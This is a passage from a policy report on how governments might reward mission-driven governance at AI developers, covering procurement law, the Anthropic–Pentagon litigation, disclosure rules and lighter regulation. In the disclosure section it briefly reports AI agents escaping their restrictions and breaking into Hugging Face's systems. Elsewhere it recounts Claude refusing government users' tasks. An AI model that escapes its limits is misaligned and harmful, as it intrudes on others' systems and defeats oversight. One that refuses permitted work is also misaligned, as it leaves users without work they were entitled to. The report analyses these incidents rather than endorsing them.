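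The directive allows two kinds of reserved contract. Article 20 covers organisations whose main aim is to bring disabled or disadvantaged people into work, provided these workers make up at least 30% of the staff. Article 77 comes closer to mission-driven governance. It covers organisations that have a public service mission, reinvest their profits or share them on participatory principles, and give employees or users a role in ownership or management. But it applies only to certain health, social, education and cultural services, which do not include general software. The contract can last no more than three years, and an organisation is ineligible if the same authority awarded it such a contract in the previous three years.

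Britain's Procurement Act 2023 has similar exceptions for supported employment and for employee-controlled "public service mutuals", whose reserved contracts can last up to five years. Authorities can also reserve small contracts (below roughly £140,000 for central government) for charities and social enterprises. A separate policy requires central government to give social value, such as jobs or environmental benefits, at least 10% of the score in larger competitions. Those points depend on what the supplier will do under the contract, so the policy would not justify awarding points for ownership alone.

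The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which binds the US, the EU and Britain, prohibits discrimination between suppliers from member countries. It also limits the conditions for bidding to those essential for doing the work. It exempts measures relating to the goods or services of "philanthropic institutions". This exemption might cover purchases from a charity such as LawZero, but it would be hard to extend to a public benefit corporation with outside investors.

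The safest drafting describes a protection that the buyer needs for this particular system and lets any company provide it. For example, a health service buying a diagnostic system could award five points to a bidder that shows three things:

- A named body whose members have no financial stake in the product can stop an unsafe update to it.
- That body sees the system's safety test results directly.
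- Managers responsible for sales cannot dismiss its members.

The buyer should publish the weight it gives the governance criterion and the evidence it will accept, and should accept equivalent arrangements. The contract can then require 60 days' notice of any change to the governance body's powers, and let the buyer leave without penalty if the change weakens them. A developer with a mission guardian would easily meet these conditions, but Google could also meet them by setting up an independent committee for the product. Accepting such equivalents makes the criterion legally safer but less useful for encouraging mission guardians, because the committee would have no say over the rest of the company. Governments often buy AI through a cloud provider or software company, which must then obtain the same promises from the developer.

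### Anthropic's two limits on military use

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself.

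In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

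Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

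The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Defense Department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

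The direct contract, at $100 million a year, was worth about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The greater danger was that other customers would leave. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions, if they stood, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

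Meanwhile, the department kept negotiating. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable security threat. Two days later, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and government agencies reportedly began to use it.

### Two courts and two statutes

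Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had provided different routes for challenging the two designations.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
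| Practical effect | Also blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising them, and had acted without first giving it a fair hearing. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. It cited a fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. But the government later accepted that Anthropic had no access to models already running on military systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

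Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that several agencies had taken no final action against it. She also stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The appeals court was more favourable to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, describing Anthropic's potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the department had ample grounds for seeing a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The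 majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, and had given it a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. One concerns sabotage by an adversary, which is a hard label to apply to a company that openly refuses a contract term, while section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person". The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin pointed to two years in which the same limits had caused no security concern, and to officials' complaints about Anthropic's behaviour in the press. The majority in Washington focused on the refusal itself.

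On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

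For now, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Contractors may also stop using Claude where the law doesn't require it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the San Francisco case conceded that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even as a general tool for writing military software, though those concessions concerned the designation that Lin struck down. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

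### The government's case

The government's basic argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military uses lawful tools, and that a company accountable to a trust and its shareholders should not have a veto. Michael said that Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on that during an attack. Thayer (2026) argues more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work.

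The department also feared that a developer with strong moral views might build them into the next version of a model without telling anyone. Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models would not prevent this, because the company trains each new version before handing it over. The appeals court took the danger seriously, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down during operations.

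The incidents behind these fears were less serious. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned a supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei then told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there is no sign that anyone at the company tried to stop it. The department could also test each new model before using it, though tests may not reveal behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

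The government therefore had a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker one for telling every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. That order punished the company well beyond what was needed to protect military systems, and the government's own lawyers did not defend the order's full breadth in court.

### What the dispute means for a purchasing preference

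A law that rewards mission-driven governance would be hard to reconcile with a rule that every AI contract must permit any lawful use. A guardian's purpose is to let the company refuse some lawful and profitable activities. If the buyer treats every such refusal as a security risk, a developer could earn five points for having a guardian and then lose the contract over a refusal that the guardian made possible.

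The dispute does not show that Anthropic's trust caused the refusal. The company's chief executive led the negotiations, and the public record contains no decision by the trustees. *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, Bloomberg Government, 2026) nevertheless links the refusal to the company's structure. It argues that Anthropic exists mainly to develop AI safely, so it cannot easily justify a controversial contract as income for good causes, whereas OpenAI can because its profits help fund a charity. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. That fits the argument, but a difference between the two chief executives could also explain it.

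Anthropic kept two limits, but it was not cautious in everything. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* notes that Anthropic relaxed its pledge to pause risky development one day before Amodei's public refusal, and that the military had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. A buyer that wants to reward restraint should ask which specific limits a developer will keep, rather than infer them from its reputation.

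Legislators could reduce the risk of punishment by making agencies list the uses they need before companies bid. An agency that needs autonomous targeting could then reject a supplier that will not permit it, while a tax office could still buy from that supplier. The law could also require an agency to try choosing another supplier before it uses a security designation, and to show evidence of likely sabotage, not just a disagreement over terms. The statutes already require officials to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin found no record of which alternatives the department had considered, so a new law should require officials to record the alternatives they consider.

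### Purchasing compared with grants and legal forms

Purchasing rules can take effect sooner than a new legal form or tax exemption. A city council can adopt a preference by ordinance and apply it to its next contract, although a federal price preference needs an act of Congress. Governments can also withdraw purchasing rules quickly, as Hegseth's January order showed. A developer deciding whether to create a permanent guardian should give little weight to a preference that the next administration might reverse.

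Contracts can also influence foreign developers, but only those that want the business. Google would not give a trust control of its board for an advantage of at most $5.3 million on a $100 million contract, so a preference would mostly reward governance structures that already exist. Grants and computing time can do more to shape the governance of young laboratories.

An agency that has built its work around one AI system will find it harder to drop the developer for breaching governance terms. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude, and a hospital system or benefits office with less money might need longer. A right to terminate the contract is therefore of little use unless the agency also has a second supplier, data in a form that other systems can read, and a promise of service during the switch. Short, renewable contracts let the buyer check more often whether the developer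 still qualifies, but they require more frequent tenders.

AI developers can also become dependent on the governments that buy from them. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers, and investors still bought its shares in November. A small nonprofit that earned most of its income from one defence ministry could not have kept refusing for long, whatever its charter. Governments that want to support such laboratories through purchasing should spread the contracts among agencies with separate budgets and avoid becoming the only customer that keeps a laboratory open.

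## Duties to disclose who controls a developer and how it serves its mission

Officials can apply eligibility tests, grant conditions and purchasing criteria only if they can see the documents and decisions these refer to. Developers publish some of these voluntarily, and others become public by chance. The best public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee uses its powers emerged only because of a trial. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

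The same group checked OpenAI against the 20 commitments it had made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It found that OpenAI was keeping five. It could only presume that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because OpenAI had published nothing showing whether it was.

### What developers should publish

Outsiders need every document that affects the guardian's powers, because one document can override the terms of another. Before Anthropic's listing, for example, an unpublished agreement apparently let investors overrule the trust that the charter protected.

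A charter alone can show how easily a company could give up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), which a mission statement would not show. Listed companies must file their charters, so *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) could compare all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023. Only four required more than an ordinary majority to give up PBC status, although 13 of the other 15 protected other parts of their charters that way.

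Charters do not show whether a guardian uses its powers. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers had noticed some of the suspicious activity weeks earlier. Even the date when the Foundation's safety committee heard about the incident is not public. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the committee has its own staff, and noted that two directors who joined both OpenAI boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

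Progress on the mission is the hardest thing to report honestly. Experts told AP that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Any developer with that freedom can choose flattering measures, such as how many people use its products. The guardian should therefore approve the measures a year in advance, and at least one should be a measure that could embarrass the company, such as the number of models it released before finishing their safety tests.

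A short model list could look like this.

| Subject | What the developer publishes | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Control documents | Charter, bylaws, trust instrument, and any investor, voting, lending or supply agreement that affects the guardian or the board | Prices and technical specifications |
| Guardian's members | Names, terms, who chose them, and empty seats | Nothing |
| Overrides | Every attempt to remove, overrule or bypass the guardian, and the result | Security details, for a fixed period |
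| Use of powers | Number of decisions the guardian reviewed, changed, delayed or refused, or a statement that there were none | Technical reasons; names of staff who objected |
| Conflicts | Directors' and guardians' shareholdings, other posts and business ties, and the decisions they sat out | Exact value of small holdings |
| Resources | Guardian's budget, staff and advisers; its requests for information and how many management met | Individual salaries of junior staff |
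| Serious incidents | Dates on which the incident began, managers learned of it and the guardian learned of it | Details that would help an attacker |
| Mission progress | Results on the measures chosen a year earlier, including missed targets | Trade secrets behind the results |

The developer should report changes in the first three subjects within a few days, since investors could use a new override power long before the next annual report. It can report on the rest annually, but it should tell the guardian about any serious incident immediately.

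California's SB 53, the 2025 law on advanced AI, has a good rule on withholding information. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Rosenbacke and colleagues would also set a time limit on secrecy and let a supervisor read the full record. Under their proposal, a developer could withhold the content of a decision record but would have to disclose that the record exists. Only the supervisor would receive the names of staff who objected, so that a junior engineer could object safely.

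Governance documents should need few redactions. A clause on who can dismiss a director would not help a hacker, and a developer can black out the price in an investment agreement while leaving the investor's veto visible. The supervisor still needs a right to inspect the originals, because otherwise only the developer could check whether its redactions were justified.

### How many companies file the benefit reports they owe

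American states have required mission reports from benefit corporations for more than a decade. Most states follow a model law that requires the company to publish an annual report assessing itself against an outside organisation's standard, but doesn't require an outside audit. Delaware requires only the two-yearly statement to shareholders, which need not be public (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 366*). All 19 listed PBCs were Delaware companies, as are OpenAI and Anthropic, so the weaker rule applies to the most influential companies.

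Even the stricter rule has not produced many reports. In July 2014, Murray looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia (*An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, 2015). Of the 100 still active, eight had one, while he had expected 30 to 60. Wilburn and Wilburn examined 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report and many had no website (*Benefit Corporations*, 2019). In New Hampshire, two years after the state's law took effect, more than two dozen of 55 benefit corporations had issued no public report (*B Corp's paperwork puzzle*, NH Business Review).

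These were mostly small firms, and some may never have started trading. A manager at one told Murray that the firm had not written a report because it had no revenue yet, apparently unaware that the law still required one. An AI developer with a large legal department would probably file on time, so the quality of the reports is a better guide to what officials would receive than the number of firms that filed.

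Italy has a similar legal form, the *società benefit*, with an annual impact report. D'Angerio's *Benefit societies, is it an identity crisis after 10 years?* describes a study of 120 such companies by the consultancy Goodpoint. In their reports, 13% of the companies did not state the public purposes set out in their own articles. Performance indicators appeared in 65% of reports, and another 26% had only narrative or generic descriptions. Only 9% assessed what had changed for the people the company was supposed to benefit. In Wilburn and Wilburn's study, the best American reports came from companies that had already cared about social responsibility or held B Corp certification, which suggests that the legal duty itself added little.

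Some states have stronger versions. New Hampshire's statute, published by the New Hampshire General Court, requires a company that has restricted its board's powers to report who exercises them instead, which is a useful precedent for the first item on the model list. Minnesota revokes a company's status if it does not file by the end of March, under Minnesota Statutes' *Annual Benefit Report* (2025), though the company can regain it within 30 days for $500.

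Automatic revocation costs little to administer, but it would be a poor penalty for an AI developer, because managers who found the mission inconvenient could escape it by deliberately not filing. Minnesota discourages this by letting shareholders demand the fair value of their shares if the failure to file was intentional, but that protects only the investors, not the public. Daily fines that leave the mission duties in force would be better.

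### What the new AI laws require on governance

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A committee of managers would probably satisfy that requirement. The developer does not have to explain who elects its directors or whether anyone independent can stop a release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment.

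The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its clause on internal governance is the same, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can require further publications by regulation if they would help safety and transparency (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). New York might therefore be able to adopt part of the model list without a new statute.

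The RAISE Act also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private company names everyone with at least 5%, while a publicly traded company names only those with at least 50%. OpenAI would have to name its Foundation and Microsoft. At Anthropic, neither Amazon nor Google comes close to 50%. The trust elects most of the board, but its single share has no claim on profits, so it may not count as an owner. The co-founders' company would count only if the office treats its 50.1% of the general vote as an "interest". The statement would therefore be least informative about Anthropic, whose control is the hardest to work out from its ownership.

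The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a disclosure rule about guardians, though it is voluntary. Signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to make someone responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, such as a board committee or an independent body, and to give those responsible enough resources. A board committee at a conventional company would meet these terms as easily as a trust. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework for managing these risks, but they publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

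| Rule | What it covers on governance | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC law | Board's own account of progress on the public benefit | Shareholders | None specified |
| SB 53 | Internal governance of catastrophic risk | The public; a state emergency office also gets summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same in more detail, and large owners | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement |
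| EU code and AI Act | Who oversees serious risks, and with what resources | The AI Office; summaries for the public | For breaching the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | Voting control, large holders, directors' conflicts, important contracts | The public, once the company lists | Fines and investors' lawsuits |

### What Anthropic had to reveal before it listed

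A company that offers shares to the American public must describe the rights attached to each class of stock, name its large shareholders and disclose directors' dealings with the company. It must also file its charter and its most important contracts. These duties protect investors, but they have revealed more about who controls an AI developer than any AI law has.

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October 2026 disclosed the terms of the founders' special share, previously known to the public only from press reports, and showed which shareholders have no vote. A separate part of its risk factors covered what Anthropic calls its "novel capital and corporate governance structure". The company's filings also disclosed its losses and spending commitments, which show how much it depends on outside finance.

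All this became public only 24 days before the shares began trading, five years after the company's founding. By then the founders and existing investors had settled the terms. OpenAI is still private and filed its listing papers confidentially, so the public cannot yet read an equivalent account of it.

Securities law is also designed to tell investors what they need to know, which is different from what the public needs to know. The prospectus states the trust's purpose, describing it as "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees", but the rules do not specifically require a record of what the trustees have done. If they approved a release despite alarming test results, the company would have to disclose the decision only if it was important to investors. A listed company must report a director's departure within four business days, but it probably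 does not have to report the departure of a trustee who helps choose the directors.

A legislature could extend the useful parts to private developers above a revenue threshold, such as SB 53's $500 million. This would cost little because the documents already exist and investors' lawyers have read them.

### Penalties, audits and protection for staff

The maximum penalty under SB 53 equals what Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes during the first nine months of 2026. An AI Act fine of 3% of revenue for those nine months would be about $1 billion. In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the RAISE Act creates no right for private parties to sue either. Small fines may still work where a developer fears the embarrassment of a public case more than the fine, but a developer that wants to hide an override could easily afford them. The threat of losing a tax benefit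 or a contract would be a stronger deterrent.

Holding individuals responsible for a report is another way to make it credible. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company must certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. For a governance report, the chief executive and the guardian's chair could sign separate statements. A chair who thought management had withheld test results could then refuse to sign, and the public would see that the signature was missing.

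Auditors could verify much of the model list without judging whether an AI system is safe. They would check the reported number of delays against the minutes, or the date the guardian received a test result against the company's emails. The Minnesota statute and the model law both state that benefit reports need no audit. That is reasonable for a small business such as a bakery, but a developer with billions in revenue can afford an audit.

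Staff may know about information that is missing from the files auditors examine. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

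These protections have two gaps for mission-driven governance. First, they cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company lawyer who learned that managers had misled the guardian would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and misleading a trustee may break a contract or a promise without breaking any law. Second, the internal reports go to the company's directors, not to the guardian. OpenAI's overlapping boards happen to partly solve this problem, but Anthropic's trustees would depend on a director to tell them.

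The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A better rule would protect any employee or contractor who reports a breach of the governance documents, and would name the guardian as someone they may report to. Legislators cannot assume that mission-driven companies will arrange this themselves. *La Governance delle Società Benefit in Italia* (Fia and Pontini, 2025) surveyed more than 3,300 Italian benefit companies. Of the 12% that replied, 53% had a confidential channel for reporting misconduct. Most respondents were tiny firms, which have less need of such a channel.

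### Consumer law and false claims about a mission

Google DeepMind's stated mission, as Lévesque records, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and the purpose clause in Anthropic's charter is nearly the same. Customers cannot tell from the wording that only Anthropic's has legal effect. American consumer law prohibits claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. But courts usually treat grand aspirations as puffery, which no sensible buyer relies on, so a suit over "benefiting humanity" would probably fail.

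Specific claims are easier to test. In 2002 California's Supreme Court allowed a suit under the state's consumer laws over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. A developer that told customers an independent trust could stop any release would be making the same kind of claim. Prosecutors could check that claim against the trust agreement if the law required the developer to publish the agreement.

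Since September 2026, the EU has barred companies from using generic terms such as "eco-friendly" in marketing unless they can prove excellent environmental performance. A similar rule could reserve a phrase such as "independently governed for the public benefit" for developers that pass an eligibility test. Conventional companies could still describe their good intentions, but they could not imply that anyone can enforce them.

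### Whether disclosure changes what developers do

A legal duty to keep published promises gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, and it risks a penalty under SB 53 if it breaks that framework. Not For Private Gain found the new framework narrower in several ways than OpenAI's existing voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. The voluntary policy commits OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability in certain dangerous fields, and to have outsiders test its models and safeguards. It also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The legal framework leaves out the commitment to stop, mostly covers models released outside the company, and provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from others.

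This does not prove that OpenAI became less careful. The voluntary policy stayed in force, and the company paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level for cyber capabilities. Lawyers at almost any company would advise against promising a regulator more than the law requires. The fault is largely in the design of SB 53, which penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks but lets them decide how demanding most of the contents are.

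Legislators could specify the minimum each developer must disclose, and require it to publish a comparison of its legal and voluntary commitments with a reason for every difference. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might already prohibit a developer from falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

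The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, whose work Murray reviews, criticise mandated disclosure more generally. They argue that it rarely succeeds, because lawmakers, companies and readers must all do a difficult job well, and that it distracts governments from better regulation. Benefit reports fit this criticism. Two companies admitted to Murray that they had produced no report, yet their customers could not have sued them for it. Shareholders can sue, but none of the 19 charters in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* made it easier for them. That study nevertheless considers stricter statutes premature, because 16 of the 19 companies signalled commitment in some other way, such as B Corp certification or shares with extra votes for founders. This is a fair reason to let companies choose their own safeguards, but they should still have to disclose which ones they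 choose.

Unlike reports from benefit corporations, those from AI developers would have few but capable readers. Half a dozen reports a year would go to attorneys general, purchasing officials, rival companies' lawyers and specialist journalists, some of whom can act on what they read. Notice of an override could let an attorney general object before the override takes effect, and a cut in the guardian's budget could trigger a review of the developer's eligibility for support. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a record makes people answerable, but that accountability also requires a possible consequence.

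How many disclosures a government should require therefore depends on what else it is prepared to do. A government that offers no benefits tied to governance, and has no authority that can enforce a mission, would gain little from annual reports on budgets and progress. It should still require the control documents, because they cost almost nothing to publish and a later government may need them.

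## Lighter regulation, compulsory structures and public seats on boards

Regulatory concessions are worth more to a leading developer than any grant or purchasing preference a government is likely to offer. Permission to release a model three months earlier, or protection from a very large lawsuit, might even persuade a company like Google to change its structure. But relaxing checks leaves the government less protected against a dangerous release, and taking a board seat makes it share responsibility for the company's decisions.

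McDonnell and Rozenshtein present these measures as a variant of responsive regulation, in which officials involve companies and other interested groups in a more flexible process than conventional rule-making. Even the most extreme version would still subject developers with approved governance to outside regulation.

### Fewer or more flexible checks

Letting a developer design more of its own safety tests is the more dangerous of the two proposed concessions, because the developer can choose tests that its model will pass. Less frequent scrutiny is reasonable for things that change slowly, such as record-keeping, but not for new models.

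Bank regulators already inspect some banks less often because of how they are managed. American banks normally face a full on-site examination every 12 months. The interval is 18 months for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets if it is well capitalised and examiners have rated its management highly. A bank does not qualify if somebody has acquired control of it in the past year. An AI regulator could copy both safeguards by rewarding only governance that it has inspected itself and ending the reward when control changes. However, the largest banks do not get this relief, since their failure would do the most damage, and the leading AI developers resemble them.

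Organisations can also keep their approved status after they stop meeting the standards that earned it. The US workplace safety agency exempts sites with approved safety programmes from routine inspections. In 2009 Congress's auditor found that some sites had stayed in the scheme despite serious safety failings that contributed to workers' deaths.

A simple calculation shows how much a structure must achieve to justify lighter checks. Suppose conventional developers attempt *p* dangerous releases over some period and full checks catch a share *d* of them, so that *p*(1 − *d*) reach the public. Let *p′* be the number that similar developers with approved governance attempt, and *d′* the share that lighter checks catch. If the releases are equally harmful, lighter treatment is no worse for the public when

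*p′*(1 − *d′*) ≤ *p*(1 − *d*).

If full checks catch 80% and lighter checks 60%, the condition becomes 0.4*p′* ≤ 0.2*p*. The structure must then at least halve the number of dangerous releases that developers attempt. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Governance and checks | Attempted | Caught | Reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, full checks | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Approved but with no effect, lighter checks | 10 | 60% | 4 |
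| Approved and prevents 10% of attempts, lighter checks | 9 | 60% | 3.6 |
| Approved and prevents half of attempts, lighter checks | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| Approved and prevents half of attempts, full checks | 5 | 80% | 1 |

An effect of 10%, about the most that the evidence from health care would suggest, would justify very little relief, because the lighter checks would still have to catch about 78% of dangerous releases. The last two rows show that even when a structure halves the number of attempts, relaxing the checks cancels the whole benefit, leaving the public facing two dangerous releases instead of one. The exchange makes sense only if the promise of relief persuades a conventional developer to change, or if inspectors use the time they save to catch more elsewhere.

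Regulators could estimate *d* and *d′* by experiment. Researchers would plant dangerous behaviour in some of a set of models, then one team would run the full checks on the whole set and another team would run the lighter ones. With 50 planted cases, a measured catch rate of 80% would be accurate to within about 11 percentage points. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so regulators would also need to count the models that passed the checks but were later found to be dangerous.

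The number of attempts is much harder to estimate. Developers of both kinds would have to log every proposed release, including those that managers or guardians stopped. There are too few leading developers for a reliable comparison, and no log would include projects that people never proposed because they expected a refusal. Developers may also attempt more once they know that the checks are lighter, so data from a period of full checks would not be enough to estimate *p′*.

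Without this evidence, regulators should relax only requirements that barely affect *d*, such as duplicate paperwork or the interval between audits of routine procedures. But Google is unlikely to create a guardian in return for such modest relief.

Approval should also depend on how independent the company's safety staff are, because a guardian learns about the company's models from them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The chief executive appointed the group that reviewed dangerous capabilities, after consulting the board. Its members rotated every year and had no protection from removal, so the board relied for information on people the chief executive controlled. Caputo proposes that the board ratify their appointment, protect them from dismissal and fund their work independently of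 the company's growth. He took the idea from agencies such as the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms.

Protected staff still work for the company, and Caputo thinks some outside regulation would remain necessary. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of delegating official checks to employees. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the work of certifying the plane, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

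### Liability protection under a private overseer

A government can also reduce developers' legal liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a public commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers annually. Participation would be voluntary, and developers certified as meeting the standards could not be sued in tort, the law of civil wrongs, when a customer misused their systems to harm somebody. They would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew their certification.

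Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A person defrauded over the phone cannot sue the telephone company for it. He also thinks lawsuits are an inefficient way to help victims, who receive only about half of what defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's model. Somebody harmed by a company's use of Manus would probably sue Anthropic, even if the start-up or the user was more to blame.

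The comparison with telephones is imperfect because an AI developer can train its product to refuse requests, which a telephone company cannot easily do. Liability gives developers a reason to do so. Ball's standards are meant to replace that incentive, so their quality matters a great deal.

The protection would be far more valuable than a purchasing preference. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of losing a $20 billion case over misuse, the protection would be worth $200 million a year on average. Victims would bear that loss instead, unless the private standards prevented the harm. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the threshold, a court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. This version would preserve more of the developer's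 incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

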